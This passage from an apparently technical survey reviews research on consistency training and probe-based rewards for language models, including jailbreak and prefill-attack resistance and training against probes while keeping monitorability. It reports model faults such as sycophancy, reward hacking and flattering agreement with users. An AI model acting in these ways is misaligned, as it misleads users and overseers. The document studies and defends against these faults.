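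On the four Gemma models, the two methods did about equally well, with gains of roughly 10 to 15 points. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, ACT's gain of 0.7 points was within the margin of error, and accuracy fell by 2.5 points. ACT raised Gemma 2 2B to only 64%, achieving less than half the improvement from patching all layers, so training evidently did not fully reproduce the patched state.

For jailbreaks, the researchers kept only harmful requests that the model refused when plain but answered in at least one wrapped form. The next table gives the percentage of jailbreaks that succeeded on ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests, and the percentage of harmless requests the model answered. There were only 105 harmless requests, which resemble harmful ones.

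| Model | Jailbreaks succeed: untrained | ACT | BCT | Harmless requests answered: untrained | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4 | 16.9 | 2.1 | 95.2 | 93.3 | 92.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3 | 13.5 | 3.5 | 93.3 | 95.2 | 90.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8 | 72.4 | 33.7 | 98.1 | 100.0 | 92.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 56.3 | 11.0 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 89.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8 | 52.2 | 2.9 | 98.1 | 95.2 | 73.1 |

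BCT was much more effective on every model, but it also made the models refuse more harmless requests, especially Gemini 2.5 Flash. Part of that increase came from how the researchers chose among training runs, since some other BCT settings gave smaller safety gains but fewer unnecessary refusals.

Irpan and colleagues expected consistent activations to be either too hard to train or much more effective than consistent outputs. Neither was true. At best, ACT was slightly better than BCT, and BCT is easier to implement because it doesn't need access to activations.

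### Lowering one loss does not lower the other

The two losses appear to change the model in different ways, even though the resulting behaviour is similar. Irpan and colleagues tracked both losses while training Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy. BCT increased the distance between clean and wrapped activations, which is the ACT loss, and ACT did not meaningfully reduce BCT's cross-entropy loss. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) found much the same pattern on the same model in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. In both studies, runs that combined losses did no better overall than the stronger loss alone.

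A model can therefore give consistent answers while its hidden representations move further apart. Training on outputs does not guarantee consistent truth readouts, so anyone who wants them has to measure the readouts directly. Conversely, matching the activations on a prompt does not make the model reproduce a particular response.

### Losses on attention and MLP states

ACT works on the residual stream, while Gautam and colleagues applied the loss to the separate parts of each transformer layer. These parts are attention, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector independently.

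MLP consistency training compares the MLP's internal activations on the clean and wrapped prompts, with one minus their cosine similarity as the loss. Attention consistency training compares how each attention head distributes its attention over earlier tokens. Both methods train a small set of added weights, called an adapter, in the attention layers. Switching the adapter off recovers the initial model, which supplies the fixed target.

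The researchers measured sycophancy by how much a user's suggestion raises the probability that the model chooses the suggested answer. The table shows how much of this effect remained after training, averaged over five models. A value of 1 means no change.

| Method | Held-out sycophancy questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| BCT | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| ACT | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| MLP consistency training | 0.19 | 0.10 |
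| Attention consistency training | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The losses on internal states nearly eliminated the effect, while BCT barely reduced it. This conflicts with the results of Irpan and colleagues, who found ACT and BCT about equally good, including on Gemma 3 4B, which both studies used. Irpan and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for each method. Gautam and colleagues trained adapters for one pass through 4,000 prompts, so their BCT runs may have had too little training.

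The improvements also carried over poorly to a different sycophancy test from Anthropic, where 50% means no sycophancy. The average score fell from 90% to 80% with ACT and to 84% with each of the two new methods.

After attention consistency training, the models answered an average of 27% of the harmful requests in ClearHarm, down from 35%, but for Qwen3-4B the share rose from 6% to 27%. BCT and MLP consistency training had almost no effect. The paper gives a figure for ACT in one table but states in another that it did not test ACT on jailbreaks.

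### Where losses on internal states fail

Gautam and colleagues also tested settings in which the misleading context is more than a short cue. In one, the prompt contains biographical facts about a person, each harmless on its own, and the model starts to speak as that person. They trained a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model on facts about Hitler and tested it on 44 real and fictional people. The table shows how often the model adopted the identity when given the most facts, and how safe its answers were on a scale from 0 to 100.

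| Training | Harmful people: adopts identity | Safety | Harmless people: adopts identity | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 11 | 97% | 90 |
| BCT | 0% | 100 | 0% | 100 |
| ACT | 39% | 69 | 49% | 96 |
| MLP consistency | 0% | 100 | 0% | 60 |
| Attention consistency | 49% | 49 | 52% | 98 |

MLP consistency training stopped the model from adopting any identity but made its answers worse for harmless people such as Marie Curie. The model scored exactly 60 for all twenty harmless people, which suggests it was giving much the same answers whatever facts the prompt contained.

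A more basic limit is that a loss comparing the prompt's activation vectors cannot train a model to resist prefill attacks. In these attacks, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, such as an agreement to help, and the model continues from there. Each token's vector depends only on the text up to that token, so the prompt's vectors are identical with and without the attacker's words. The loss therefore starts at zero and has no gradient. BCT avoids this problem because it trains the model's predictions after the attacker's words.

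Before training, prefills raised the rate of harmful answers by 52 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and by 36 points in Gemma 3 27B. BCT reduced both figures to 0, although its training data also included some ordinary refusals. The figures were 46 and 36 after attention consistency training, and 50 and 80 after ACT. A loss with no gradient should leave the model unchanged, so some other part of the training must have caused the rise to 80. The paper's summary also attributes a score of 0 to MLP consistency training, but that run included the BCT loss.

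The third setting is a long conversation in which a user rejects every reply. After 20 rejections, Gemma 3 27B often writes as if it were distressed. On everyday requests, a language model acting as judge rated 62% of Gemma's final replies as highly distressed. That share rose to 85–90% with the three losses on internal states and fell to 0% with BCT. Ordinary instruction tuning, with no consistency loss, also raised it, to 78%, so fine-tuning itself may account for part of the increase.

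Gautam and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of matching tokens between the two prompts. The wrapped prompt contains the user's rejections and the model's earlier replies, while the clean prompt contains only the original request. Many different activations could reduce the loss, and it does not favour those that lead to a calm reply. This explanation is plausible, but the results are less uniform than the paper claims. The researchers also gave the model a command for deleting itself. They state that models trained with the three losses used it at least as often as the untrained model, but their figures show a lower rate in five of six cases.

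The effect of this training on harmful requests is unclear. For BCT, the paper reports 0.49 before training and 0.87 after, but it describes these figures in one place as the share of harmful requests that the model answers and in another as the share that it refuses. BCT may therefore have made the model either less safe or safer on these requests.

BCT can also fail. After BCT training on the rejection conversations, the model became more resistant to biographical facts when they came before a question, but its safety score fell from 78 to 48 when they came after it. In their summary of the work, Gautam and colleagues recommend a loss on internal states when each wrapped token has a clean counterpart, and BCT when the fault develops during a response. Pairs for testing a truth readout could often meet the first condition, because the same statement can appear with and without a misleading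 cue.

### How similar are the corrections?

Gautam and colleagues measured how each method had changed the activations of Gemma 3 4B. On 300 sycophancy prompts, they subtracted the untrained model's last-token activations from the trained model's and averaged the differences. The average is a direction that represents the method's correction.

At layer 13, the directions for ACT, MLP consistency and attention consistency had an average cosine similarity of about 0.75 in the attention output and 0.79 in the MLP output. Random directions of the same length had similarities near zero, and ordinary fine-tuning produced a clearly different direction. Training with any one of the three methods also lowered the losses of the other two. What a model learns about sycophancy therefore seems to depend less on which of these three losses is used than on whether the loss applies to internal states or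 outputs.

BCT's direction had almost no similarity to the others at layer 13 and pointed partly the opposite way at layer 28, with similarities between −0.22 and −0.45. However, BCT had hardly changed this model's sycophancy, as the effect of a user's suggestion on MMLU was 0.520 before training and 0.524 after. If the comparison used the same training run, the BCT direction is not that of a successful correction.

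Patching gave causal evidence for the shared correction. The test used prompts that the untrained model answered with the user's wrong suggestion and the ACT model answered correctly. Copying one activation at layer 26 from the ACT model into the untrained model corrected 78% of these answers. The corrections may transfer easily partly because sycophancy on multiple-choice questions is a simple fault that a preference for one letter over another can reverse.

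### Consistency or just more training?

A consistency loss may improve a model because of the paired examples rather than the penalty for disagreement. *VERNIER* (Yu, 2026) separates the two with a loss on answer probabilities. Its experiments use cause-and-effect questions whose correct answers stay the same when names such as "husband" and "alarm" are replaced with placeholders such as X₂ and X₃. Qwen2.5-7B was 8 percentage points less accurate with placeholders.

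| Training | Accuracy gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 8.0 |
| Correct answers, original wording only | 9.5 |
| Original wording, with a penalty for disagreement between two noisy runs | 18.5 |
| Correct answers for both wordings, no consistency penalty | 1.0 |
| Correct answers for both wordings, with a consistency penalty | −2.5 |

The noisy runs test a generic form of consistency by processing the same text twice with different parts of the network switched off at random. This raised accuracy for both wordings, but much more for the original one, so the gap widened. Training on both wordings closed most of the gap without any penalty for disagreement. On 274 questions from another dataset, the consistency penalty even seemed to limit the improvement. The gap fell from 34.3 to 18.2 points without the penalty but only to 23.4 with it.

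The penalty did increase agreement inside the model, but without a matching improvement in accuracy. Yu converted hidden states near the output into answer probabilities and measured how much they differed between the two wordings. The difference fell from 0.155 to 0.074 with training on both wordings, and to 0.028 when the penalty was added. Most of these comparisons come from single training runs, but they show that a test of any combined loss needs a control trained on the same labelled pairs with the consistency weight set to zero.

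Labels did not always prevent a degenerate solution. At the usual learning rate, another model, Phi-3-mini, learned within 50 steps to always give the same answer, so Yu had to lower the rate and stop training early.

Yu also used patching to test whether a single direction could correct the answers. Yu copied the last token's state from the run with the original wording into the run with placeholders, about four-fifths of the way through Qwen2.5-7B. The model's answers then matched those for the original wording on 97% of questions, compared with 68.5% when the state came from an unrelated question. But adding the average difference between the two wordings' states to every state left the gap unchanged, so the correction depends on the question. A loss that only pushes activations along one fixed direction might not repair this kind of fault.

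### When the clean answer is wrong

ACT and BCT enforce invariance between clean and wrapped prompts, which is different from logical consistency. A model could accept the same contradictory statements in both, and if its activations also matched, the ACT loss would be zero. In the three-term form, ACT comes closest to a paraphrase penalty. It has no term that relates different statements or uses outside facts.

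The target is also the model's own answer, which may be false. Irpan and colleagues treat it as an advantage that their method covers questions the model gets wrong. Gemma 2 2B answers 61% of ordinary MMLU questions correctly, so about four in ten targets would be wrong on questions of that difficulty. Training on those targets would make the model repeat its error when a user disagrees, even if the user is right.

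To test what happens when the model already has a fault, Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, trained open models to show one of several faults and then applied ACT or BCT. The table gives the average change in how often the fault occurred, in percentage points. The last column shows control models, which were trained on their own most probable answers without a consistency method.

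| Fault | ACT | BCT | Training on own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | −55.2 | −48.5 | −7.1 |
| Broadly harmful behaviour after narrow training | −17.2 | −17.5 | −0.8 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 | −0.7 |

The consistency methods greatly reduced two of the faults but made sycophancy worse. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs with ACT and in 7 of 20 with BCT, though the BCT result is not significantly different from chance. The control suggests that training a model on its own answers does not by itself increase sycophancy.

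Africa and Mani argue that Irpan and colleagues got the opposite result because their models usually answered clean prompts without sycophancy, whereas the deliberately sycophantic models were often sycophantic on clean prompts too. This explanation does not fit their example very well, because its clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and contains no user opinion to agree with. Matching the clean prompt may instead lead the model to solve the problem and pay less attention to whether the user's answer is right, but the study does not test this.

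Researchers also disagree about whether consistency is a good goal in itself. Pres and colleagues regard consistency across inputs as a general principle for making models behave well, but Africa and Mani point out that a model can be consistently sycophantic or deceptive.

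## What happens when a hidden-state score becomes a reward?

Activation consistency training applies a gradient directly to a model's hidden representations. A probe's score can also influence training indirectly, as part of a reward. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to a prompt, each response gets a reward, and training makes the higher-reward responses more probable. The probe then affects what the model learns to write, and the hidden representations change only as a by-product.

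### Two routes from a probe to the weights

In its basic form, reinforcement learning changes a model's weights in proportion to the average, over the sampled responses, of

(R − b) · ∇ log P(response | prompt)

R is the response's reward, b is a baseline such as the average reward, and the gradient is the change in weights that makes the response more probable. Suppose the reward is a truth probe's readout, and four answers to a question score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. With the average of 0.6 as the baseline, R − b is 0.3, 0, −0.1 and −0.2. Training makes the first answer more probable and the last two less probable.

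The probe's weights θ do not appear in this formula, which uses the reward only as a number attached to a text. If that number comes from a frozen copy of the model, it can rise only if the text changes. A gradient sent through the probe, by contrast, pushes the representation along θ even if the model's words stay the same.

The training method may also affect how useful the probe is afterwards. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) compares supervised fine-tuning with direct preference optimisation at 1 billion parameters. Toxicity remained detectable after preference training but not after supervised fine-tuning. The paper recommends using probes in preference-based objectives rather than gradient-based penalties.

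### A sycophancy penalty

Papadatos and Freedman (2024) describe an early case in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They put a probe inside a reward model, which is a language model trained to predict which responses people prefer. People often prefer responses that agree with them, so such a model can reward sycophancy.

The researchers trained the probe on about 400 labelled examples from four datasets. The first contained opinion questions, and any agreement with the user counted as sycophantic. A probe trained on these questions alone gave a high score to every agreement, so they added film reviews, for which agreement counted as sycophantic only if the user was wrong. The other two datasets contained open-ended questions and comments on poems. At layer 16, the probe classified 94% of held-out examples correctly.

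The new reward is

R̂ = R − λ·S

where R is the original reward and S is the probe's output without the sigmoid, positive for sycophantic responses and negative for others. The researchers set λ so that the penalty varied 75% as much as the reward across responses to the same prompt. If the standard deviations of R and S are 2 and 3, for example, λ is 0.5. A flattering response with R = 5 and S = 4 then gets 3, while a more neutral one with R = 4 and S = −1 gets 4.5 and wins.

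Papadatos and Freedman used this reward to select comments rather than to train a model. They had the language model OpenChat-3.5 write up to 32 comments on a poem and kept the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-N sampling. The user either said they liked the poem, said they disliked it, or gave no opinion. GPT-4 then judged how often the comment was more positive when the user gave an opinion than when they gave none. The difference between the "like" and "dislike" rates would be zero for a model that ignores the user's opinion.

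On 300 poems, selection with the original reward of UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, widened this gap as the number of comments grew. Selection with the penalised reward narrowed it. Selection with a second reward model, Starling-RM, narrowed the gap even without the penalty, and adding the penalty narrowed it further.

The penalty can select less sycophantic comments, at least on a task that resembles one of the probe's training sets. The result does not show that the comments became more accurate, because a model that praised every poem equally would also have no gap.

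### Factuality probes as rewards

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the AI interpretability company Goodfire went further and trained a model, Gemma-3-12B-IT, to hallucinate less. A model hallucinates when it presents a false claim as fact. They used questions that call for long, factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to web search, supplied the labels for four probes.

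1. One probe locates factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each claim is a hallucination.
2. When the second probe flags a claim, the model chooses whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and writes a short text that does so.
3. A third probe scores retractions, and a fourth scores corrections.
4. The reward is the score multiplied by two ratings from the original Gemma model, for legibility and for staying on topic.

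The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so no gradient could pass from them into the model in training. After 360 training steps, hallucinations fell by 58% compared with the original model. This figure includes the use of the probes while the model answers, with the best of 32 sampled corrections for each flagged claim. It has three sources:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
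|---|---|
| The trained model's own answers contain fewer hallucinations | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into an answer make its later claims more accurate | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions resolve individual claims, net of new errors | 13 |

Only the first row measures what the trained model does without help from the probes. Inserting corrections has a large effect even without training. Goodfire's summary of *Features as Rewards* gives a 24.9% reduction for the untrained model from the effect in the second row.

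The smaller gain of 10% seems to be real. It did not come from saying less, since the trained model made 63.4 factual claims per answer and the original made 63.6. The trained model's largest drop on ten standard benchmarks was 2 points. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, while Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000.

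The researchers also tested the probes after training. On the trained model's activations, 85% to 88% of the claims that the monitoring probes flagged were hallucinations, but the probes missed about four in ten hallucinations. These figures can't be compared with the hallucination probe's earlier score of 0.94 on a ranking measure, so they don't show whether that probe became less accurate. The researchers then used the reward probes to choose the best of 32 corrections, once with the original model's activations and once with the trained model's. The success rates were essentially the same, though this test covered only one training run.

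A newer system uses a similar reward for answers based on retrieved documents. Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, trained three adapters on one language model: one rewrites the question, one selects passages, and one writes the answer. All three receive the reward

R = α·F1 − λ·H

F1 measures the word overlap between the answer and a reference answer. H is a risk score between 0 and 1 from a small frozen network called the critic. The critic's inputs are the lengths of the output vectors of selected attention heads, averaged over the answer's tokens. The researchers trained it on true and false answers from TruthfulQA.

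The next table gives the percentage of answers with claims that the documents don't support. MMOA-RAG is an existing system with several cooperating parts and a reward based on F1.

| Language model | MMOA-RAG | With the critic's risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 31.98 | 21.24 |
| Llama3-8B | 30.27 | 24.65 |
| Llama2-13B | 31.03 | 27.69 |

The improvements are large for such a weak critic, which scored 0.76 on held-out TruthfulQA pairs, where 0.5 is chance. But this table compares two whole systems, so it does not isolate the critic's contribution. When Jia and colleagues removed the critic from their system on Qwen3-8B, average F1 fell by 2.59 points, which is evidence that the critic helps the system answer correctly.

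The critic was also trained on a different property from the one in the table. It learned from TruthfulQA labels, which mark whether an answer is true, but the test checks whether the documents support the answer. A true claim that appears in none of the documents should get a low risk score, yet it would count as an error in the test.

### Aligning the hidden states of correct solutions

Reinforcement learning can also include a hidden-state term that is not a reward. *Right Makes Might* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents Hidden-Align, which adds a loss on hidden representations when training models on maths problems. The model writes ten solutions to each problem, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. The ordinary training method, DAPO, uses only this result. Hidden-Align also makes the hidden representations of the correct solutions more alike.

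It uses the last layer's vector at the token just before the marker that introduces the final answer. If P is the set of all pairs of correct solutions to a problem, the loss is

L_cos = 1 − average over P of cos(hᵢ, hⱼ), and L = L_DAPO + 0.001·L_cos

Correct solutions already have an average cosine similarity of about 0.84 at this position, so L_cos starts near 0.16. Its gradient goes directly into the hidden representations, with no probe involved.

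| Model | Untrained | DAPO | DAPO with Hidden-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.8 | 37.4 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.5 | 52.0 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.8 | 60.3 | 65.7 |

The figures are accuracy in per cent, averaged over eight sets of maths problems. The gains of 3.8, 6.2 and 5.4 points are substantial, but they depend on precise settings. On four of the sets, Qwen3-4B scored 41.7% with DAPO and 49.7% with Hidden-Align. Halving Hidden-Align's loss weight reduced its score to 43.8%, and multiplying the weight by five reduced it to 40.4%. Using another layer or token position gave between 41.0% and 44.2%. Pulling all the solutions together, correct or not, gave 42.6%.

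It is not obvious why the method works. The last layer's vector at this position is used only to predict the next token, which is the start of the answer marker whatever the answer is, so any benefit must come from changes to the weights of the layers that produce the vector. Giving every problem the same vector is again a degenerate solution. Wang, Yuan and colleagues say that a term in the gradient prevents this collapse, but the term only keeps the gradient perpendicular to the vector and does not stop all the vectors from pointing the same way.

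Hidden-Align addresses factual correctness only in a narrow sense. Known answers, supplied as labels from outside the model, determine which solutions the loss compares. The loss measures how similar those solutions are, not whether they are correct. The experiments cover only maths problems whose answers a program can check.

### Why a better readout may not give a better answer

A probe and the model's output layer apply different weights to the same hidden state h. Suppose the model answers "Yes" when u·h is positive and "No" when it is negative, where u is the difference between the output weights for the two words. If h = (2, −2), the probe's weights are θ = (1, 0), and u = (0.1, 1), the probe outputs σ(2) = 0.88, but u·h = −1.8, so the model answers "No". Moving h along θ improves the answer only to the extent that θ and u point in the same direction.

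*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper et al., 2023) studied disagreements between probes and the models' own answers in two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. The probes were more accurate on all three datasets. For GPT-J, the difference ranged from 0.7 points on questions from web searches to 20.6 points on a set of true and false claims.

Cases where the probe was confidently right and the model's answer confidently wrong, which would suggest that the model encoded the right answer but gave another, were common only on the true and false claims. Elsewhere, most disagreements occurred either because the model gave a confident wrong answer while the probe was uncertain, which happened often, or because the probe and the model did better on different questions. Averaging the two raised GPT-J's accuracy on science questions from 88.6% with the probe alone to 90.5%.

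Newer evidence suggests that part of the gap between probes and a model's answers can have an even simpler explanation. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "Yes" every time. A probe on its hidden states ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with a score of 0.96. Ranking them by the difference between the model's output scores for "Yes" and "No", which needs no probe, scored 0.89.

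Most of the information had therefore reached the output, but even the invalid conclusions got a higher score for "Yes" than for "No". Adjusting one number, the threshold between the two answers, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Comparing the probe with the output scores can also show that a model has not worked out the answer at all. On a task about following long paths across a grid, the probe reached only 0.58 and the output scores 0.54. These tasks concern logic and space, so the results may differ for facts. Still, anyone planning to use a probe as a reward should first check whether the output scores rank the answers just as well.

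For factual questions, *Inside-Out* (2025) reports a larger gap. Across three language models, scores from hidden states measured an average of 40% more knowledge than scores from outputs. But for 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers that a model generated were wrong, so a reward from even a perfectly accurate probe would have no correct answer to reinforce.

### Checks after training

Optimisation can improve a probe's score without making the model more truthful. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* reports a related failure in robotics, where choosing actions with much higher scores, computed from the controller's internal features, did not make the robot more successful. Researchers therefore need evidence of truthfulness that does not come from the probe used in training.

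One check is to train a fresh probe on the new model's activations and compare its accuracy with that of a probe on the original model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) does this after training models with gradients passed through probes for harmfulness and dishonesty. Fixed probes gave poor results, but probes updated throughout training made the models less harmful and more honest. Fresh probes were then about as accurate as those on the original models. Retrained probes also recovered high accuracy in the toxicity study. Researchers must still test the model's behaviour separately.

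The same 2026 study measured honesty with MASK, which tests whether a model's answer under pressure contradicts the belief it states when not under pressure. A model that sincerely states a falsehood can pass, so MASK cannot replace a test of factual accuracy. The researchers chose which versions of the model to analyse partly by their MASK scores, so those scores may be better than they would be on new questions. They tested the chosen versions for harmfulness on a separate set of 40 prompts.

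A held-out factual test also needs an independent source of truth. Prasad and colleagues held out 999 questions, but Gemini judged the answers with much the same procedure that produced the probes' training labels. A mistake that Gemini makes consistently could therefore enter the reward and also count as correct in the evaluation. The researchers checked some of the labels by hand to reduce this risk.

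## How do the logical and factual terms work together?

In a combined loss, the factual term sets the readouts of some statements, and the logical term passes those values on to related statements that have no labels. Researchers appear to have tested only partial combinations, so the full objective below is an illustration.

### An illustrative objective

L = L_task + α·(L_neg + L_imp) + β·L_fact

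- L_neg is the average of (p(A) + p(not A) − 1)² over statements and their negations.
- L_imp is the average of max(0, p(A) − p(B))² over rules of the form "A implies B".
- L_fact is the average cross-entropy over labelled facts.

Poulis and colleagues trained their probes with only a factual term of this kind. They subtracted the average activation from every vector and left out the constant b, so the readout at the average activation is exactly 0.5.

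Suppose A is "A bat is a mammal", with the label "true", and B is "A bat is warm-blooded", with no label. The readouts are 0.9 for A, 0.3 for its negation and 0.2 for B. Then L_neg is 0.04, L_imp is 0.49 and L_fact is 0.11. As with semantic loss, the first training steps lower p(A) despite the separate label when α = β = 1, because the slope of the total loss with respect to p(A) is 0.4 + 1.4 − 1.11 = 0.69. With α = 1, β must exceed 1.62 to prevent this. A simpler remedy is to replace p(A) in the implication penalty with the label's value, 1, so that the penalty becomes (1 − p(B))² and changes only p(B).

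### What each term decides

The table shows how many ways a probe can answer all ten yes–no questions with full confidence and no penalty. The probe is unrestricted, meaning it can give any readout to any text.

| Constraints | Labellings left |
|---|---|
| Negation only | 1,024 |
| Negation and a rule between two unlabelled statements | 768 |
| Negation and three labelled facts | 128 |
| The same, with a rule between two unlabelled statements | 96 |
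| The same three facts, with a rule from a labelled truth to an unlabelled statement | 64 |

Negation gives the "Yes" and "No" texts opposite truth values but doesn't determine which is true, so ten statements have 2¹⁰ possible labellings. Each labelled fact halves that number. If neither A nor B is labelled, the rule "A implies B" excludes only one of their four combinations, the one in which A is true and B is false. If A is labelled true, the rule makes B true, which halves the number of remaining labellings. If B is labelled false, the rule makes A false, which also halves the number. If A is labelled false, the rule excludes nothing.

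The most useful facts to label are therefore true statements that are premises of many rules and false statements that are conclusions of many rules. If each of the seven unlabelled statements were the conclusion of a rule whose premise is labelled true, the only consistent labelling would make all seven true.

A linear probe can permit fewer labellings, because one set of weights has to answer every question. Its answer depends only on the sign of θ·(h̃⁺ − h̃⁻), where the bracket is the difference between the vectors of the two texts. For n questions in d dimensions, with no special alignment between the difference vectors, the number of labellings that some θ can produce is

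2 · [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)]

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. For ten questions this gives:

| Dimensions | Possible labellings |
|---|---|
| 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 92 |
| 5 | 512 |
| 10 or more | 1,024 |

In two dimensions, the answer to each question flips twice as θ turns through a full circle, so there are 20 labellings in all. Three labelled facts leave about three labellings on average, compared with 128 for the unrestricted probe.

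Real hidden representations have thousands of dimensions. With 2,880 dimensions, a linear probe could still produce all 1,024 labellings of ten questions. Linearity starts to rule out labellings only when there are more questions than dimensions, and ruling out half of them would take 5,760 questions. With fewer questions, the labelling the probe produces depends on how it is trained. Weight decay, which Poulis and colleagues used, penalises large weights and so favours directions along which the paired texts lie far apart. The experiments with distracting features showed that such a direction may be unrelated to truth.

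### How far a label spreads

Let b be the readout for B, and suppose the activations alone suggest 0.2. If A has the label "true" and implies B, a simple version of the trade-off is to minimise

(b − 0.2)² + α(1 − b)²

The squared distance from 0.2 represents everything else that the probe or model has to fit. Setting the slope, 2(b − 0.2) − 2α(1 − b), to zero gives

b = (0.2 + α) / (1 + α)

| α | b |
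|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.84 |

The unlabelled statement crosses from "false" to "true" at α = 0.6. Without the label, the rule has much less effect. If the activations give a value of 0.9 for A and both readouts can move, they settle at 0.67 and 0.43 when α = 1, and even a very large α would only bring both to 0.55.

At α = 1, the readout for B rises from 0.2 to 0.6 whether or not the label is correct, because the formula uses the label and not the fact. If the label is correct, B is true and the error falls from 0.8 to 0.4. If the label is wrong and B is false, the error rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Even with a wrong label, the error falls if B is true for some other reason (a bird is warm-blooded without being a mammal). The shift reduces the expected squared error if B has more than a 40% chance of being true.

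The effect weakens along a chain of rules. If B implies C, and the activations also point to 0.2 for C, then at α = 1 the readouts settle at 0.52 for B and 0.36 for C. But one statement can be the premise of many rules. BeliefBank supplied about 13 rules per training fact, so one wrong label there could shift a dozen other readouts.

Facts can also affect one another without any explicit rule. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that a model trained to place "Bergadena", an invented name that sounds like a city, in Greece then made errors about real cities such as Milan. Placing "Loc_fcfb42" in Greece had no such effect, even when the model was trained on many new facts. The paper attributes most of the damage to overlap between the representations of new and stored facts. Unlike the bat example, where a change spreads through a rule, this effect depends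 on how similar the names are. A combined loss that changes the model's weights could produce both effects. The paper reduced the errors about existing facts with self-distillation, which uses the model's own predictions as training targets.

### A tested combination on a frozen model

*ContraCluster* (2023) describes earlier classifiers that combined labels with a consistency term. They learned from cross-entropy on a few labelled examples and from a penalty for giving different predictions on randomly altered copies of the same unlabelled example.

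Mi, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Consistency as a Bridge*, tested a version that can use hidden representations and includes a logical relation. Their method, LaaB, detects false answers:

1. A language model answers a question and then judges, with "Yes" or "No", whether its answer is correct.
2. One small network, the answer detector, estimates whether the answer is true. Another, the judgement detector, estimates whether the "Yes" or "No" is correct.
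3. If the judgement is "Yes", the answer and the judgement are either both right or both wrong. If it is "No", exactly one of them is right.

The detectors' inputs can be hidden states, output probabilities at each layer or attention patterns. Each detector is trained with its own cross-entropy loss on labels, and the detectors share a logical loss that penalises the gap between two estimates that should be equal. For example, if the model judges its own answer to be wrong by saying "No", that judgement is correct exactly when the answer is false. If the answer detector gives a 0.3 chance that the answer is false, and the judgement detector gives a 0.8 chance that the judgement is correct, the gap is 0.5.

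Mi and colleagues report that LaaB improves the detection of false answers on four datasets using four language models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Only the answer detector runs after training, so the method adds little computation at inference.

The logical term adds no labels, because the label of the judgement follows from the label of the answer. If both detectors matched their labels perfectly, the logical loss would be zero. Any benefit must come from the different features the two detectors use. LaaB relates only two statements per question and has no implication term. Since the language model stays frozen, LaaB tests the two terms as a way to measure truthfulness, not as a way to train the model to be truthful.

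### Majority votes in place of facts

*Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model's weights with pseudo-labels instead of labelled facts. The model answers 4 to 15 wordings of each question. If more than half of the wordings produce the same answer, that answer becomes the pseudo-label, and a cross-entropy loss makes it more probable for every wording. Training skips questions that have no majority answer.

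Another loss term aligns the model's outputs across wordings. If seven of ten wordings produce "Yes", the method might take the three most confident of those seven as its reference group and pull the other four, along with the three that did not produce "Yes", towards the group's average. Hejabi and colleagues call this representation alignment, but the loss term compares output probabilities, not hidden states.

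The table shows the average change for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on eleven datasets, in percentage points. Agreement is the chance that two random wordings of a question get the same answer. Swarm distillation is an earlier method that pulls all wordings towards their average without a vote.

| Training | Agreement | Mean F1 | Spread of F1 across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm distillation | −0.38 | +1.40 | −0.47 |
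| Pseudo-labels only | +11.68 | +8.36 | −3.05 |
| Pseudo-labels and alignment | +11.62 | +8.94 | −3.29 |

The pseudo-labels account for nearly all of the improvement. The alignment term adds 0.58 points of F1, mostly from three datasets, and does not raise average agreement. The full method also worked on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, raising agreement by 14.21 points and F1 by 7.98.

Hejabi and colleagues examined the hidden states only after training. In the last layer, just before the answer, the vectors for different wordings of a question became more similar on ten of the eleven datasets, and their cosine similarity rose by an average of 0.040 across all eleven. On four inference datasets, the average vectors for different labels stayed at least as far apart as before, so the representations had not collapsed. Irpan and colleagues had found that training on outputs moved activations further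 apart, but they measured squared distance on prompts with misleading cues. The two results therefore do not contradict each other, and they show that an output loss has no fixed effect on hidden representations.

A majority vote does not provide factual grounding, because every vote comes from the same model, which may repeat a misconception in all ten wordings. For example, on WiC, a dataset that tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, a majority existed for 99.6% of the validation questions, but the majority answers had an F1 score of 1.20 out of 100. Such a low score probably means that the model gave the same answer to almost every question. Training raised Qwen's agreement on WiC from 85.0% to 87.0% but lowered its F1 from 11.5 to 10.0.

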